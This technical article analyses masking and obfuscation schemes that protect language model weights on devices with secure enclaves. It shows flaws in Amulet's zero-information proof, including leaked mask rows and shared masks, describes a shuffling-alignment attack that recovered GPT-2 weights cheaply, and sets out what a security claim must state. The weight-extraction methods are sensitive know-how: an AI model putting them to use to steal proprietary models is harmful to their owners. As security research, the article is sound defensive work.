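Masking schemes keep their secrets inside an enclave, so a proof for them can take a different form. One kind of mask hides the weights completely. Suppose weights are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the enclave adds a uniformly random number from the same range to each and takes the remainder modulo 256. If the weight is 37 and the random number is 200, the GPU receives 237. It would also receive 237 if the weight were 40 and the random number were 197, and the enclave is equally likely to pick either random number. The attacker may know from the base model that the weight is probably close to 37, but learns nothing more about it from seeing 237.

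With ordinary decimal numbers, the mask is usually normally distributed noise. If the enclave masks the same weights many times with fresh noise, the attacker can average the copies to estimate the weights. With noise of standard deviation 1, averaging 10,000 copies leaves an error of about 0.01. The modular mask doesn't have this weakness, because its masked copies are uniformly random and their average reveals nothing about the weight.

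Undoing a dense mask takes the enclave as much computation as the original multiplication, which is 589,824 multiplications for each row of data if W is a 768 × 768 matrix. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* therefore calls such a mask self-defeating.

The enclave has to mask the data as well as hide W. If the GPU sees the true inputs and outputs of a layer, 768 independent rows of each give a system of linear equations that determines W.

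### Amulet's zero-information claim

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, found a way to use dense masks without undoing them at every layer. The enclave multiplies each weight matrix by random invertible matrices on both sides and gives the result to the GPU:

$$\widetilde{W}_i = Q_{i-1}^{-1}\, W_i\, Q_i.$$

It also turns the input X into PXQ₀ and adds a one-time random mask, whose effect the GPU removes after the first layer. When the GPU multiplies the masked data by the masked weights, the inner masks cancel:

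$$(P X Q_{i-1})\,(Q_{i-1}^{-1} W_i Q_i) = P\,(X W_i)\,Q_i.$$

The result is already masked for the next layer, so the enclave acts only at the beginning and the end. On a laptop, the protected models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected models on the GPU, and ran 8 to 9 times faster than models entirely inside the enclave. Each inference also needs fresh masks, which the device can prepare while idle. This takes about 0.7 seconds for the smallest GPT-2.

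Mao and colleagues claim that everything the attacker sees has zero mutual information with the weights of each layer, over any polynomial number of chosen inputs. Such security would hold even against unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that obfuscated programs running without an enclave cannot be this secure, even for simple logical formulas, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think unlikely. Amulet can aim for this security because the enclave keeps some of the masks.

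If the claim were true, it would hold against an attacker who has the base model. The data visible to the GPU would have the same distribution for every possible W, so it would reveal nothing new about W, whatever the attacker already knew. But the proof has problems.

The theorems assume that the masks are uniformly random invertible matrices, but no uniform distribution over all invertible real matrices exists. Amulet instead draws each entry between −1 and 1. The proof shows that many different W could have produced a given masked matrix, but it would also have to show that each was equally likely to have done so. In the one-dimensional case, the masked weight is ws/q, where w is the weight and s and q are random numbers between −1 and 1. A masked value of 10 is then ten times as likely if w is 10 as if w is 1.

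**The layers share masks.** Mao and colleagues argue that layers which leak nothing separately leak nothing together. In an attention block, however, the masked value matrix is N⁻¹W_vS and the masked output matrix is S⁻¹W_oN. Anyone can multiply them and get

$$N^{-1}\, W_v W_o\, N,$$

which has the same eigenvalues as the private product W_vW_o, and the same sum along the diagonal. For example, if W_vW_o has diagonal entries 2 and 3 and zeros elsewhere, and N has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the attacker sees a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0, 3). The diagonal still adds up to 5. This happens however the enclave draws the masks, so the combined claim of zero information is false.

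**The GPU receives one of the masks.** This is the most serious problem. BERT and GPT-2 apply a function called GELU to each number separately, which does not work on data that a dense mask has mixed. Amulet has the GPU exchange the dense masks for shuffles, apply GELU and then put the dense masks back. For the last step, the GPU uses the matrix

$$M_4 = \pi_4^{\top} E_2\, \pi_2^{\top}\, Q.$$

The two matrices π only shuffle rows, and E₂ only selects positions. Together they can reorder the rows of Q and insert rows of zeros, but they don't change the numbers in those rows. If Q has rows (0.3, −0.7) and (0.9, 0.2), then M₄ might have rows (0, 0), (0.9, 0.2), (0, 0) and (0.3, −0.7). The attacker can read every row of Q but doesn't know their order.

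The attacker can use the rows of Q to cancel the dense mask on one side of the layer's weights, leaving the columns only shuffled. If another GELU comes before the layer, the attacker can remove the mask on the other side in the same way. The attacker could then use the public base model to recover the order, as in the attacks on shuffled weights. Amulet reuses Q for every inference, so the attacker has to do this only once. The theorem about these steps includes M₄ in what the attacker sees, but the proof dismisses M₄ in one sentence.

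All three problems follow from the published formulas, and an implementation might differ from those formulas. Mao and colleagues did not run an extraction attack. Against an attacker with the base model, they offer the zero-information claim and plots showing that the masked weights are distributed differently from the original ones.

Withholding M₄ alone would not repair the scheme, because the GPU also receives the true inputs to GELU in shuffled order. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on cryptographic protocols that rely on such shuffling. A vector of 100 numbers has more than 10^157 possible orders, so designers had assumed nobody could find the right one. The attacker collects vectors that are nearly equal but shuffled differently, and aligns them by pairing each number in one vector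 with the closest number in another. With enough aligned vectors, the attacker can solve linear equations for the weights.

On GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, this took about $1 worth of queries. The recovered weights had shuffled rows and columns but computed the same function. Li and colleagues did not test Amulet. They got their nearly equal vectors from small random errors in the cryptographic protocol. An attacker might get such vectors from an image model by changing a picture slightly.

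### What a security claim must state

Amulet's claim is hard to judge partly because it doesn't specify whether the attacker has the base model. A claim about an obfuscated model needs five items, which the table lists for the column-mixing scheme that *Understanding the Security Boundary* proposed as a defence against its own attack, Collapse.

| Item | Why the claim needs it | The column-mixing scheme |
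|---|---|---|
| Family | It determines what is secret and what is public | Private fine-tunes of public models; tests on BERT-base, a vision transformer and two Qwen2.5 models |
| Attacker's knowledge | A proof or test for one attacker may fail for a better-informed one | The base model, every masked copy that reaches the GPU, and labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the training set; no attacks on the enclave's hardware |
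| Black-box baseline | Obfuscation can't protect what queries reveal | A surrogate trained from the base model on the same examples, with an average accuracy of 62.40% |
| Definition | It determines what counts as a break | The attacker wins if the copy's accuracy is at most 5 percentage points below the private model's |
| Evidence | A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, while a test covers one | No proof; one attack, not adapted to the scheme, with an average accuracy of 62.23% |

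The definition in this claim doesn't match its baseline. In the StolenLoRA experiments, surrogates built from queries and the base model came within 5 points of the private model on indoor scenes and on flowers. An attacker with enough queries would win the game on such tasks without looking at the masked weights, so no scheme could be secure. The definition would also count a copy that scored 80% as a failed attack if the private model scored 91%, even if queries alone gave only 62% and the other 18 points came from the masked weights.

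A better definition would count any clear gain over the baseline as a break. The scheme would meet this definition on average but fail it for the smaller Qwen model on the sentiment task, where the masked weights raised the attacker's accuracy by almost 16 points in a single training run.
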